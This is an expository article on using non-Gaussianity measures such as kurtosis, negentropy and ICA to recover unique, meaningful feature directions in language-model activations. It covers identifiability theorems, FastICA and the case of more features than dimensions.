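# When non-Gaussianity objectives recover unique, meaningful features inside neural networks

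## Why look for non-Gaussian directions in a network's activations?

A non-Gaussianity objective measures how far the distribution of a set of numbers is from a Gaussian, or bell curve. Statisticians developed these objectives to find revealing views of data with many variables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, now apply them to language models. They collect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and look for directions along which those numbers are far from Gaussian. They hope that each such direction corresponds to something the model represents, such as the word "after" or the format of an academic citation.

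A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is an activation. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 768 numbers in each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer L as a plain sum:

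h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The starting vector h_0 is the embedding of the input token. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Treating a feature as a direction means assuming that the network records it by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation, with a larger multiple when the property is stronger. Projecting the activation onto that vector then gives a rough estimate of the feature's strength. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image network that was given a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both together. The activations for the first two pictures added up to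 something close to the activation for the third, although adding the pictures themselves would give only a blur. The same was true of photographs of a real dog and a real cat. But researchers have also found features that occupy several dimensions and representations that depend on nonlinear transformations, so Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation, not a law.

A model that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot make all their directions perpendicular to each other. It can still use nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between them. This arrangement, called superposition, would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

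The coordinates of the residual stream offer little guidance about where features lie. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. No comparable operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so features may lie along any direction. Anyone looking for them without labels has only the activations to work from.

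### What variance leaves undecided

Principal component analysis (PCA), the obvious method to try, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, called it "something of a blunt instrument" because it works only when the directions of large variation are also the interesting ones. Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit* gives an example where PCA fails. He took points in two clearly separate clusters on a plane, added eight variables of Gaussian noise, and rotated the ten-dimensional result at random. The clusters were invisible in all 45 scatterplots of one variable against another, and in the plot of the two largest principal components.

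A better way of ranking variances would not help, because the covariance matrix (the table of every coordinate's variance and every pair's covariance) does not contain the answer. Suppose that each activation, after subtraction of the mean, is a mixture x = As. The entries of s are the strengths of independent features, scaled to variance 1, and the columns of A are their directions. The covariance of x is then AAᵀ. Now let U be any rotation and replace A by AU:

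(AU)(AU)ᵀ = A(UUᵀ)Aᵀ = AAᵀ

All the proposed feature directions can change while the covariance stays exactly the same. PCA gives a definite answer only because it requires the directions to be perpendicular, and a network's features need not be perpendicular.

Whitening shows the same ambiguity in its simplest form. It is a linear change of coordinates that gives the data variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, so the covariance matrix is the identity, I. Rotating whitened data by U leaves the covariance unchanged, since UIUᵀ = I, so variance cannot determine which rotation is correct. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) note in *Independent Component Analysis* that whitening reduces the n² unknown entries of a general mixing matrix in n dimensions to the n(n−1)/2 degrees of freedom of a rotation. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, this leaves 294,528 unknowns, about half of the original 589,824.

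If the features were Gaussian, the search could go no further than whitening. Whitened Gaussian data has the same distribution after any rotation, so only a departure from Gaussian shape can favour one rotation over another.

### Why mixtures look Gaussian and single features do not

The central limit theorem states that, under certain conditions, the sum of many independent random quantities tends toward a Gaussian distribution. A random direction in activation space mixes small contributions from many features, so the projection of activations onto it should be close to Gaussian. The projection onto a direction that isolates one feature is not such a sum, so it can be far from Gaussian. If the feature responds to only a few tokens, the projection will be near one value for almost all tokens and far from it for the rest. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) starts from this intuition and reports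 that random directions did give projections close to Gaussian in the three language models it examined.

The usual measure of the difference is excess kurtosis. For a quantity y with mean μ it is

excess kurtosis = E[(y − μ)⁴] / (E[(y − μ)²])² − 3

where E stands for the average. The fourth power gives enormous weight to values far from the mean, and the division by the squared variance removes the effect of scale. Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a Gaussian. Heavy tails give positive values and flat distributions give negative ones.

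Take the simplest selective feature, one that equals 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p). Its fourth central moment is

p(1−p)⁴ + (1−p)p⁴ = p(1−p)[(1−p)³ + p³] = p(1−p)[1 − 3p(1−p)]

Dividing by the squared variance, p²(1−p)², gives 1/(p(1−p)) − 3, and subtracting 3 once more gives

excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1−p)) − 6

The table shows this for several values of p. It also lists how many standard deviations an "on" token lies from the mean, and the excess kurtosis of an equal mixture of 100 independent features of the same kind.

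| Fraction of tokens with the feature on | Distance of an "on" token from the mean | Excess kurtosis of the feature | Excess kurtosis of 100 mixed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −2 | −0.02 |
| 0.21 | 1.9 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 | 9.95 |

The last column follows from two rules that Hyvärinen and Oja give for unnormalized kurtosis, which is E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])² for a quantity y with mean zero. The kurtosis of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their kurtoses, and scaling a quantity by a factor c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴. In an equal mixture of n features with total variance 1, each feature has weight 1/√n. If each feature alone has kurtosis k, it contributes k/n² to the mixture, and the n contributions add up to k/n.

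This smoothing is weaker when features are rare. If each of n features is on with small probability p, the kurtosis of the mixture is roughly 1/(np), where np is the average number of features on at one token. With a hundred features that each fire on one token in a thousand, the mixture stays at exactly its resting value on about nine tokens in ten, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. The central-limit argument needs many features to be on at the same token, not just many features in the dictionary.

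The second row of the table shows a feature that a search maximizing kurtosis would miss. The feature is on for about 21 percent of tokens and has two sharply separate values, so its distribution is far from Gaussian, yet its excess kurtosis is zero. So although high kurtosis is evidence of a rare feature, low kurtosis does not show that a direction contains no feature.

An alternative measure, negentropy, does not have this blind spot because it is zero only for a Gaussian. It is the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of a Gaussian with the same variance, minus the entropy of the quantity itself. Negentropy is hard to estimate from data, so practical methods usually take the average of a simpler function, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, and compare it with the average that a Gaussian would give. This logarithm grows much more slowly than a fourth power, so a few extreme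 tokens affect the average less.

### What each search maximizes

Projection pursuit, named by Jerome Friedman and John Tukey in 1974, is the oldest and most general of the relevant methods. The analyst chooses an index of how interesting a one-dimensional projection of the data is, and a computer adjusts the direction until the index reaches a local maximum. PCA is the special case in which the index is variance. Friedman and Tukey designed their index to find clusters, so it is high for projections that are spread out overall but have many points close together. Jones and Sibson showed that, on whitened data, this amounts to measuring departure from a parabola-shaped distribution, which is an odd choice for the least interesting shape. They proposed an entropy-based index that is lowest for a Gaussian projection, and Huber (1985), in *Projection Pursuit*, suggested the same. A result of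 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, cited by Stuetzle, gives this choice some support. Under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are nearly Gaussian, so a non-Gaussian one is at least unusual. Unusual projections are not always useful, though, and Jones and Sibson found some in their own example that helped little in interpreting the data.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a whole set of directions together. It starts from the model x = As above, whitens the data, and then finds the rotation whose coordinates have the largest total non-Gaussianity. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, among uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, the mutual information (a measure of all statistical dependence, zero only for independent quantities) equals a constant minus the sum of the negentropies. Maximizing total non-Gaussianity, measured by negentropy, therefore makes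 the coordinates as independent as possible. If the data are a mixture of independent features, the directions are those features. If not, ICA still returns a set of directions, but they are only projection pursuit directions. Because the result is a rotation, basic ICA can never return more directions than there are dimensions, which is a problem if the network uses superposition.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the standard tool in this field, have no such ceiling. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of dimensions. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimizes

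E[ ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

Here h is the activation, the columns of D are the dictionary directions and z holds the coefficients. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training favours few and small coefficients. Equivalently, an SAE maximizes reconstruction accuracy minus this penalty on the coefficients.

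We would expect SAE directions to have heavy tails, even though that formula doesn't include Gaussianity, because a coefficient that is zero on nearly every token behaves much like the on/off feature in the table. Liu and Han report that these directions do have heavy tails. But the two kinds of objective favor different features. Reconstruction error falls most when the dictionary covers strong, frequent features, while kurtosis after whitening does not depend on a feature's strength and rises as the feature becomes rarer.

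### Unique, real and used

We need to establish three things before calling a direction found by one of these methods a feature of the network, and establishing one does not establish the others.

One question is whether the directions are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them uniquely up to order, sign and scale. Rotating a spherical Gaussian cloud leaves its distribution unchanged, so that distribution can't identify any directions. In the ICA model, the directions are identifiable as long as at most one of the independent components is Gaussian. This is a mathematical result for an idealized case with unlimited data.

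Another question is whether the direction is real or an accident of the sample. Suppose that a single token out of a million stands apart along some direction and all the others share one value. The formula for the on/off feature, with p equal to one in a million, gives an excess kurtosis of about a million, a thousand times that of a real feature that fires on one token in a thousand. The direction with the highest kurtosis may well be unique in that sample, but it could vanish with the next million tokens. Hyvärinen and Oja note more generally that kurtosis may depend on a few observations in the tails, which may be errors.

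The last question is whether the network uses the direction. Activations can vary along a direction in a stable, sharply non-Gaussian way because the text varies that way, even if no later layer uses the variation. No statistic of the activations at one layer can settle this, because the answer depends on the weights in later layers. Testing it requires changing the activation along the direction and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it. Klindt and colleagues recommend measures of interpretability as a stand-in for the true features, which nobody can observe, but a direction can be easy to describe and still have no effect on what the model does next.

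## When is the most non-Gaussian set of directions unique?

As an example, two independent features each equal +1 on a random half of the tokens and −1 on the rest. If we plot one against the other, every token falls on a corner of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). Rotating the plot by 45 degrees moves the corners to (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). The covariance matrix is the identity in both cases, but only the original coordinates are independent. After the rotation, a token whose first coordinate is √2 must have 0 as its second. The rotated coordinates are also closer to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of −1 each, compared with −2 for the original features.

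### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved when ICA has a single answer. Written out column by column, the model introduced above is

x = As = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

where a₁, …, aₙ are the columns of A. Statisticians call the feature strengths s₁, …, sₙ sources. The theorem has three conditions:

- The sources are independent of each other, and none of them is constant.
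- At most one source is Gaussian.
- A is square and invertible, so there are exactly as many sources as dimensions, with no added noise.

Now suppose that someone else describes the same data as x = Bt, with an invertible B and independent sources t. The theorem states that

B = APΛ

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders columns, and Λ is a diagonal matrix, which rescales them. Every direction in the second description is therefore a multiple of a direction in the first. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a version in which the limit on Gaussian sources applies only to the first description. Once one description with at most one Gaussian source fits the data, no rival set of independent sources can fit them too, even if we allow the rival as many Gaussian sources as it likes.

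The order of the sources is undetermined because the terms of a sum can be written in any order. Their scale is undetermined because doubling aᵢ and halving sᵢ leaves the product aᵢsᵢ unchanged. The usual convention gives every source variance 1, which fixes the scale up to sign. For an on/off feature, we can choose the sign that makes the rarer state positive, so the remaining ambiguity hardly matters. The length of aᵢ then measures how much the feature moves the activation, so the convention preserves information about the feature's strength.

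Each source has two vectors, which usually differ. The column aᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Row i of A⁻¹ is the vector we project the activation onto to recover sᵢ. The two point the same way when the feature directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, the projection vector tilts away from aᵢ to cancel the other features. We compute non-Gaussianity scores from the projection, so to add a feature to an activation, we must first convert the highest-scoring projection vector into the corresponding column of A.

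Language models may well violate the theorem's conditions. Wang and Seigal (2024) note in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the rule allowing at most one Gaussian source applies only when there are no more sources than dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition. Independence is also a strong assumption, and *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that having non-Gaussian sources is no longer enough for uniqueness if independence is weakened to pairwise mean independence.

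A set of directions can be unique and still not match the factors that produced the data. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use "statistical identifiability" for getting the same representation from every training run, and "structural identifiability" for getting one that matches the hidden factors behind the data. Comon's theorem guarantees the true sources only because it assumes that the data are a linear mixture of them.

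### Why a wrong rotation cannot look independent

Comon's proof uses a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich found separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. For example, the sum and difference of the two coin-like features above must be dependent, because both features appear in each and neither is Gaussian. We can check this directly, since the difference is 0 whenever the sum is 2 or −2.

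To see why the directions are unique, let t = Cs be a second set of independent sources, with C invertible. Each entry of t is a weighted sum of the original sources, and column j of C contains the weights of sⱼ in these sums. If column j had two nonzero entries, sⱼ would appear in two independent sums, so it would have to be Gaussian. The column of each non-Gaussian source therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and because C is invertible, no two of these entries are in the same row.

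If no source is Gaussian, the proof is complete, since C only reorders and rescales. If one source g is Gaussian, its column must have a nonzero entry β in the one row where the other columns are all zero, so that entry of t is βg. If the column also had a nonzero entry γ in another row, the corresponding entry of t would be a multiple of some other source plus γg. Its covariance with βg would be βγ times the variance of g, which is nonzero, so the two entries could not be independent. The argument fails with two Gaussian sources because we can rotate the pair in their own plane and get two new independent Gaussians.

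*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a more direct proof using the Hessian of the log density (the table of its second derivatives). When coordinates are independent, their joint density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the Hessian is diagonal at every point. For whitened data, rotating the sources by U turns a diagonal Hessian D into UDUᵀ. A Gaussian source contributes the same number to D everywhere, so if all the sources are Gaussian with variance 1, D is −I at every point and UDUᵀ is diagonal for every U. The entry of a non-Gaussian source with a smooth density changes from point to point, and this variation provides the information about the directions. With at most one Gaussian source, all the entries of D differ at some point, and UDUᵀ is diagonal there only if U reorders the axes or flips their signs. On/off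 features have no density, but the proof can use characteristic functions instead, which exist for every distribution.

### The kurtosis landscape

The theorem guarantees an answer without providing a way to find it. Suppose that we have whitened the data and measure the excess kurtosis of the projection onto a unit vector u. Whitening turns A into a rotation, so we can write u in coordinates where each axis is one source. The projection is then

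y = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ, with u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ² = 1

Each source has variance 1 and excess kurtosis kᵢ. The two rules for the kurtosis of sums and multiples then give

excess kurtosis of y = u₁⁴k₁ + u₂⁴k₂ + … + uₙ⁴kₙ

Let qᵢ = uᵢ² be the share of the variance of y that comes from source i. The shares add up to 1, and the score is the sum of qᵢ²kᵢ.

Consider first the case where every kᵢ is positive. The local maxima of the score are then exactly the sources, each appearing twice, as u and −u. If a direction mixes sources i and j, moving a small share ε from j to i changes their part of the score to kᵢ(qᵢ + ε)² + kⱼ(qⱼ − ε)². This is a U-shaped parabola in ε, so either a positive or a negative ε raises the score, and no mixture can be a local maximum. At a pure source i, moving a small share ε to other sources lowers the score from kᵢ to about kᵢ − 2εkᵢ, so each source is a local maximum.

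Sources with negative kurtosis are local minima, by the same argument with the signs reversed. Maximizing the absolute value of the kurtosis can find both kinds of source, which Hyvärinen and Oja credit to Delfosse and Loubaton (1995). Forré proves that the absolute kurtosis of a projection reaches its global maximum only at the source or sources with the largest absolute kurtosis.

These results don't show how the scores of mixtures compare with those of weaker sources. For example, two on/off features that are on for about 6.7 and 2.2 percent of tokens are sources with k = 10 and k = 40. A direction at an angle θ from the weaker source has a score of 10cos⁴θ + 40sin⁴θ.

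| Angle from the weak source | Share of variance from the strong source | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (weak source) | 0 | 10 |
| 26.6° (valley) | 0.2 | 8 |
| 39.2° | 0.4 | 10 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 23.1 |
| 90° (strong source) | 1 | 40 |

The score is lowest where q₁k₁ = q₂k₂, because the two sources' contributions to the slope cancel there. The weak source then has a share of 0.8 and the strong source 0.2, and the score is 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 40 = 8. Beyond 39.2 degrees from the weak source, every mixture scores higher than the weak source itself. A researcher who kept all directions with an excess kurtosis above 10 would keep more than half of the directions in this plane but discard the weak source, which is a true feature.

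The imbalance grows quickly when features differ in rarity. A mixture has the same excess kurtosis as its weaker source when the stronger source contributes a share q₂ = 2k₁/(k₁ + k₂) of the variance. For on/off features active on 10 and 0.1 percent of tokens, with excess kurtosis 5.1 and 995, this share is about 0.01. A direction that takes little more than 1 percent of its variance from the rare feature and the rest from the common one therefore has a higher kurtosis than the common feature alone, so high kurtosis is poor evidence that a direction represents a single feature.

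Being a local maximum is much better evidence that a direction is a true source. If the ICA model holds, any small turn away from a source with positive kurtosis lowers the score, whereas some small turn away from a mixture of such sources raises it. To find the weaker sources, a search can consider only directions perpendicular to those it has already found, because the sources are perpendicular in whitened coordinates. In the example, once the search has found the strong source, the only direction left in the plane is the weak one.

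### Features that kurtosis misses

Comon's theorem requires the sources to be non-Gaussian, but a search that uses kurtosis needs a stricter condition, because a non-Gaussian source can have zero excess kurtosis. An on/off feature that is on for a fraction p = (1 − √(1/3))/2 of tokens, or 21.1 percent, has zero excess kurtosis and so contributes nothing to the score in any direction. If the other source has an excess kurtosis of 40, the feature's direction is a flat minimum of the score, and turning 20 degrees towards the other source raises the score from 0 to only 0.55.

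One feature with zero excess kurtosis does little harm if all the others have nonzero kurtosis, because it is the direction left over at the end. Two are a problem. If both are on for 21.1 percent of tokens, independently, the tokens form four tight clusters at the corners of a square in their plane. Both features are off for 62.2 percent of tokens, only the first is on for 16.7 percent, only the second is on for 16.7 percent, and both are on for 4.5 percent. The right axes are obvious from a scatterplot, yet the excess kurtosis is 0 in every direction of the plane, as it would be for a Gaussian. The model is therefore identifiable, but a kurtosis search can't find the right axes. For such a search, the rule "at most one Gaussian source" becomes "at most one source with zero excess kurtosis".

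Hyvärinen and Oja regard non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis as very rare. Exactly zero kurtosis would be a coincidence, but features that are on for 20 to 22 percent of tokens all have kurtosis between −0.25 and 0.25, which is close enough to zero to make them hard to separate in practice.

A search using skewness, which uses the third power instead of the fourth, would find this feature, since the feature's skewness is √2 and a Gaussian's is 0. It would miss others, such as Forré's example of a variable that equals a one sixth of the time, −a another sixth and 0 otherwise. That variable has zero excess kurtosis, and its skewness is also zero because it is symmetric. Adding higher powers helps, but can still miss some variables. *A zero-cumulant random variable and its applications* (Petrochilos and Comon, 2006) constructs non-Gaussian complex-valued variables whose cumulants (the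 family of quantities that includes variance, skewness and kurtosis) are zero at every order from three to seven. Only a Gaussian has zero cumulants at all orders above two, but no practical search checks them all.

### The log-cosh contrast

A function that a search maximizes to separate sources is called a contrast. The log-cosh approximation to negentropy gives the contrast

[ E log cosh(y) − E log cosh(ν) ]²

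where y is a projection with variance 1 and ν is a standard Gaussian variable. The second average is a constant, about 0.375. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can provide a contrast for ICA, including functions that are robust against outliers. For large values log cosh(y) is nearly |y| − 0.69, so a token 30 standard deviations from the mean adds about 29 to the sum over tokens. With the fourth power it would add 810,000.

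For on/off features, the average of log cosh is 0.098 when the feature is on for 1 percent of tokens, 0.280 at 10 percent and 0.434 at 50 percent. It equals the Gaussian value of 0.375 at about 22.5 percent, so log cosh can't distinguish a feature at that frequency from a Gaussian. Kurtosis has the same problem at 21.1 percent, where the average of log cosh is 0.367, so log cosh does little better there. Unlike negentropy, a single average can match the Gaussian value even when the distribution is not Gaussian. A second search with a different kind of function, such as skewness, is a simple precaution.

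### How FastICA finds a direction

FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja developed, is a standard way of maximizing such a contrast. It uses the derivative g of the chosen function and the derivative g′ of g. For log cosh these are g(y) = tanh(y) and g′(y) = 1 − tanh²(y). For kurtosis we can use g(y) = y³ and g′(y) = 3y². The search for one direction goes as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from the activations and whiten them. Call the result z.
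2. Choose a random unit vector w.
3. Compute the projection y = w·z for every token.
4. Replace w by E[z g(y)] − E[g′(y)] w, where E is the average over tokens.
5. Divide the new w by its length.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until w stops changing, apart from its sign.

To find another direction, the algorithm starts again with a new random vector and, after each update, subtracts its components along the directions already found. Another version updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular again after each round.

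The first term in step 4 is a weighted sum of activations, with weights that depend on how far each token lies along the current direction. With a cubic g, a token at 30 standard deviations gets a weight of 27,000, while with tanh no weight exceeds 1. The second term subtracts what Gaussian data would have contributed, so whatever remains comes from the non-Gaussian part of the data. For standard Gaussian data, integration by parts gives E[z g(w·z)] = E[g′(w·z)] w, so the two terms cancel exactly.

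For the cubic version we can follow the update exactly. In coordinates where each axis is a source, entry i of E[z y³] is

E[sᵢ(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)³] = wᵢ³(kᵢ + 3) + 3wᵢ(1 − wᵢ²) = kᵢwᵢ³ + 3wᵢ

because every other term contains the mean of some source as a factor, and the means are zero. The average of g′(y) is 3, since y has variance 1. Subtracting 3wᵢ leaves

new wᵢ = kᵢwᵢ³, before division by the length

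In the example with k = (10, 40), let r be the weight of the strong source divided by that of the weak one. Each step replaces r by 4r³. Starting from an equal mixture, r goes from 1 to 4 and then to 256, so two steps isolate the strong source almost perfectly. Starting 20 degrees from the weak source, r goes from 0.364 to 0.193, 0.029 and 0.0001, so the search ends at the weak source. The boundary is r = 1/2, which is the valley at 26.6 degrees. If the starting angle is random, about 30 percent of searches in this plane end at the weak source. For the pair of features on 10 and 0.1 percent of tokens, the boundary is only 4.1 degrees from the common feature, so fewer than 5 percent of random starts lead to the common feature. Without the step that excludes earlier directions, repeated searches would mostly find the rare feature again.

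The update also shows what happens to sources with zero kurtosis, Gaussian or not. Their weight is zero after a single step.

Other contrasts may not share this simple landscape. Forré gives an example with two independent sources that have the same distribution, with three narrow peaks at −1.5, 0 and 1.5 that contain 40, 20 and 40 percent of the probability. The model is identifiable, and the algorithm is a gradient method that maximizes the likelihood using the exact distribution of the sources. It still has a stable resting point at a 45-degree rotation, where both outputs are equal mixtures of the sources. A search that starts nearby will converge there and return the wrong directions. Running the search from many starting points and comparing the final scores partly guards against this. But if two searches on the same data disagree, the model doesn't necessarily have several answers,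 because one search may have stopped at a poor local optimum.

### Several Gaussian sources

Comon's theorem fails with two or more Gaussian sources, but the directions of the non-Gaussian sources are still unique. This follows from a more general theorem, which Forré takes from the work of Kagan, Linnik and Rao. If the same data can be described by independent sources in two ways, any direction in one description that is not a multiple of a direction in the other must belong to a Gaussian source.

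Suppose that 20 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions carried independent non-Gaussian sources and the other 748 were Gaussian. The 20 directions would be identifiable, but the 748-dimensional Gaussian block could rotate freely, with 748 × 747/2 = 279,378 degrees of freedom. An ICA program set to extract 768 components would still return 768, and 748 of them would be arbitrary. So it makes little sense to ask whether a layer's ICA solution as a whole is unique, because part of it can be fixed while the rest is not.

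If the non-Gaussian sources depend on each other, even less is certain. For example, a feature's values may lie evenly around a circle in some plane. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, and the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane. The data then identify the plane, which is clearly non-Gaussian, but no particular axes within it.

Non-Gaussian component analysis is designed for this situation. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2005) models the data as a signal confined to a small subspace plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise may be as large as the signal, so PCA can't separate them by variance. The signal may have any distribution, with any dependence between its coordinates. The method estimates only the subspace that contains everything non-Gaussian.

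Their method uses the fact that, for whitened data and any smooth function h, the vector

β(h) = E[z h(z) − ∇h(z)]

lies in the non-Gaussian subspace, where ∇h is the gradient of h. The reason is the same cancellation as in FastICA. Along any direction perpendicular to the subspace the data are standard Gaussian and independent of the rest, so integration by parts makes the two terms equal and β(h) has no component there. When h(z) = g(w·z), the formula becomes step 4 of FastICA.

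With real data, each β(h) lies only approximately in the subspace, with an error that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n) for n samples. Blanchard and colleagues compute the vector for many functions, rescale the vectors so that all have about the same estimation error, and discard the short ones, which are mostly noise. PCA on the remaining vectors then gives the subspace. One analysis can combine functions that respond to heavy tails with functions that respond to flat distributions, so a direction that one function misses may still be detected by another. The method does not identify individual features, and the analyst must choose the dimension of the subspace in advance.

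### Sources that are almost Gaussian

The theorem classifies sources as either Gaussian or non-Gaussian, but sources in real data can be so close to Gaussian that their directions are hard to find. Two sources in a plane, each with an excess kurtosis of 0.1, are non-Gaussian, so their directions are uniquely determined. But excess kurtosis is 0.1 along each source direction and 0.05 along the equal mixture between them, so a search has to measure it to within a few hundredths to distinguish the sources from the mixture.

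*Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, 2014) studies how much non-Gaussianity is enough to identify the mixing matrix. In its model, each source follows a Gaussian distribution with probability 1 − β and some other fixed distribution with probability β, and β shrinks as the number n of observations grows. For any β above zero, the mixing matrix is identifiable in theory. But if β shrinks faster than 1/√n, the observed distribution of the data comes as close to the distribution under a wrong matrix B as to the distribution under the true matrix A, as long as AAᵀ = BBᵀ. This suggests that the data then determine only the covariance AAᵀ, which leaves the same ambiguity as PCA. If β shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the two matrices become distinguishable, under some further conditions.

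The important quantity is thus β√n. If 1 percent of observations are non-Gaussian, it reaches 1 at 10,000 tokens, and if 0.1 percent are, it reaches 1 at a million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since the constants depend on the distributions and the matrices. In simulations with two sources, Sokol and colleagues could clearly distinguish the matrices when β was n^(−0.25). For rates between about n^(−0.3) and n^(−0.5), the results were unclear even with 50,000 observations, because the sample size needed grows very fast as the rate approaches 1/√n.

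Rare features may be easier to find than this result suggests. Sokol and colleagues measure the distance between cumulative distribution functions, which depends on how many observations are out of place and hardly at all on how far out they are. If 100 tokens in a million lie 30 standard deviations from the mean along one direction, β√n is only 0.1, yet those tokens make the direction unmistakable. The result applies best to features whose values overlap with the Gaussian bulk of the data.

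*Stability of the Ghurye-Olkin Characterization* (2024) studies an approximate version of a theorem that extends Darmois and Skitovich's from single variables to vectors. If mixtures of independent vectors are almost independent of each other, certain sums of those vectors must be almost Gaussian. The paper uses this to prove a stability result for separating non-Gaussian sources. So when the sources are far from Gaussian, a badly wrong set of directions should leave enough dependence to measure, given enough data.

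## Can kurtosis find features when there are more of them than dimensions?

Comon's theorem assumes that there are exactly as many features as dimensions. Under superposition, a network with d dimensions represents m > d features. The model x = a₁s₁ + … + aₘsₘ can still describe the activations, but A has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. A projection vector isolates one feature only if it is perpendicular to the directions of all the others. When those directions span the space, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to them all, so every projection mixes features. A kurtosis search can still find a feature if the mixture along that feature's direction is less Gaussian than the mixtures along nearby directions.

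### What whitening does to surplus features

Data with more features than dimensions can still be whitened, but *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual next step, finding a rotation, fails. Let B be the mixing matrix after whitening, so that BBᵀ = I. B has more columns than rows, so it isn't a rotation. Its columns can't all be perpendicular, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions. When ICA searches for a rotation, it therefore returns at most d directions, which are perpendicular in the whitened space even though the features are not.

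The columns b₁, …, bₘ also become shorter. Their squared lengths add up to the trace of BBᵀ, which is d, so the average is d/m. As in the square case, a projection onto a unit vector u gets a share qᵢ = (u·bᵢ)² of its variance from feature i, and its excess kurtosis is the sum of qᵢ²kᵢ. But qᵢ can't exceed the squared length of bᵢ, so it can no longer reach 1. With eight times as many features as dimensions, a feature with a column of average squared length supplies at most an eighth of any projection's variance, so it adds at most 1/64 of its own kurtosis to the projection's.

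### The directions can still be unique

*Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) presents a theorem Eriksson proved with Visa Koivunen. If the sources are independent, none of them is Gaussian, and no column of A is a multiple of another, then the data determine the number of columns, and the columns themselves up to order and scale. The theorem puts no upper limit on m. The condition on the columns is necessary because two features on the same line, such as a and −a, act as a single source.

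Eriksson distinguishes this from separating the sources, which means recovering their strengths with a linear map. Separation requires the columns of A to be linearly independent, so it is impossible when m exceeds d. The data may not even determine the distributions of the strengths. He gives an example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in which two different distributions for the third source produce the same data.

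A single Gaussian source causes more trouble here than in the square case. Take two exponential variables s₁ and s₂ and two standard Gaussians r₁ and r₂, all independent, and let the activation be

x = (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂)

Wang and Seigal show that it has two descriptions with three independent sources each:

| Directions | Strengths |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | s₁, s₂ − r₁ + r₂, r₁ + r₂ |
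| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) | s₁ + r₁, s₂, r₂ |

The last source in each row is Gaussian, but its direction differs between the rows. The direction can change because a Gaussian source affects only the covariance, which stays the same if the other sources gain or lose the right amount of Gaussian noise. Wang and Seigal prove that A is identifiable with one Gaussian source exactly when no two columns are collinear and no linear combination of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ equals bbᵀ for a vector b that isn't collinear with any column. In the example, the second condition fails for b = (1, 2), since bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ. Almost every A satisfies this condition if m is at most d(d−1)/2, but almost none does if m exceeds that number by more than one. For GPT-2 Small, d(d−1)/2 is 294,528.

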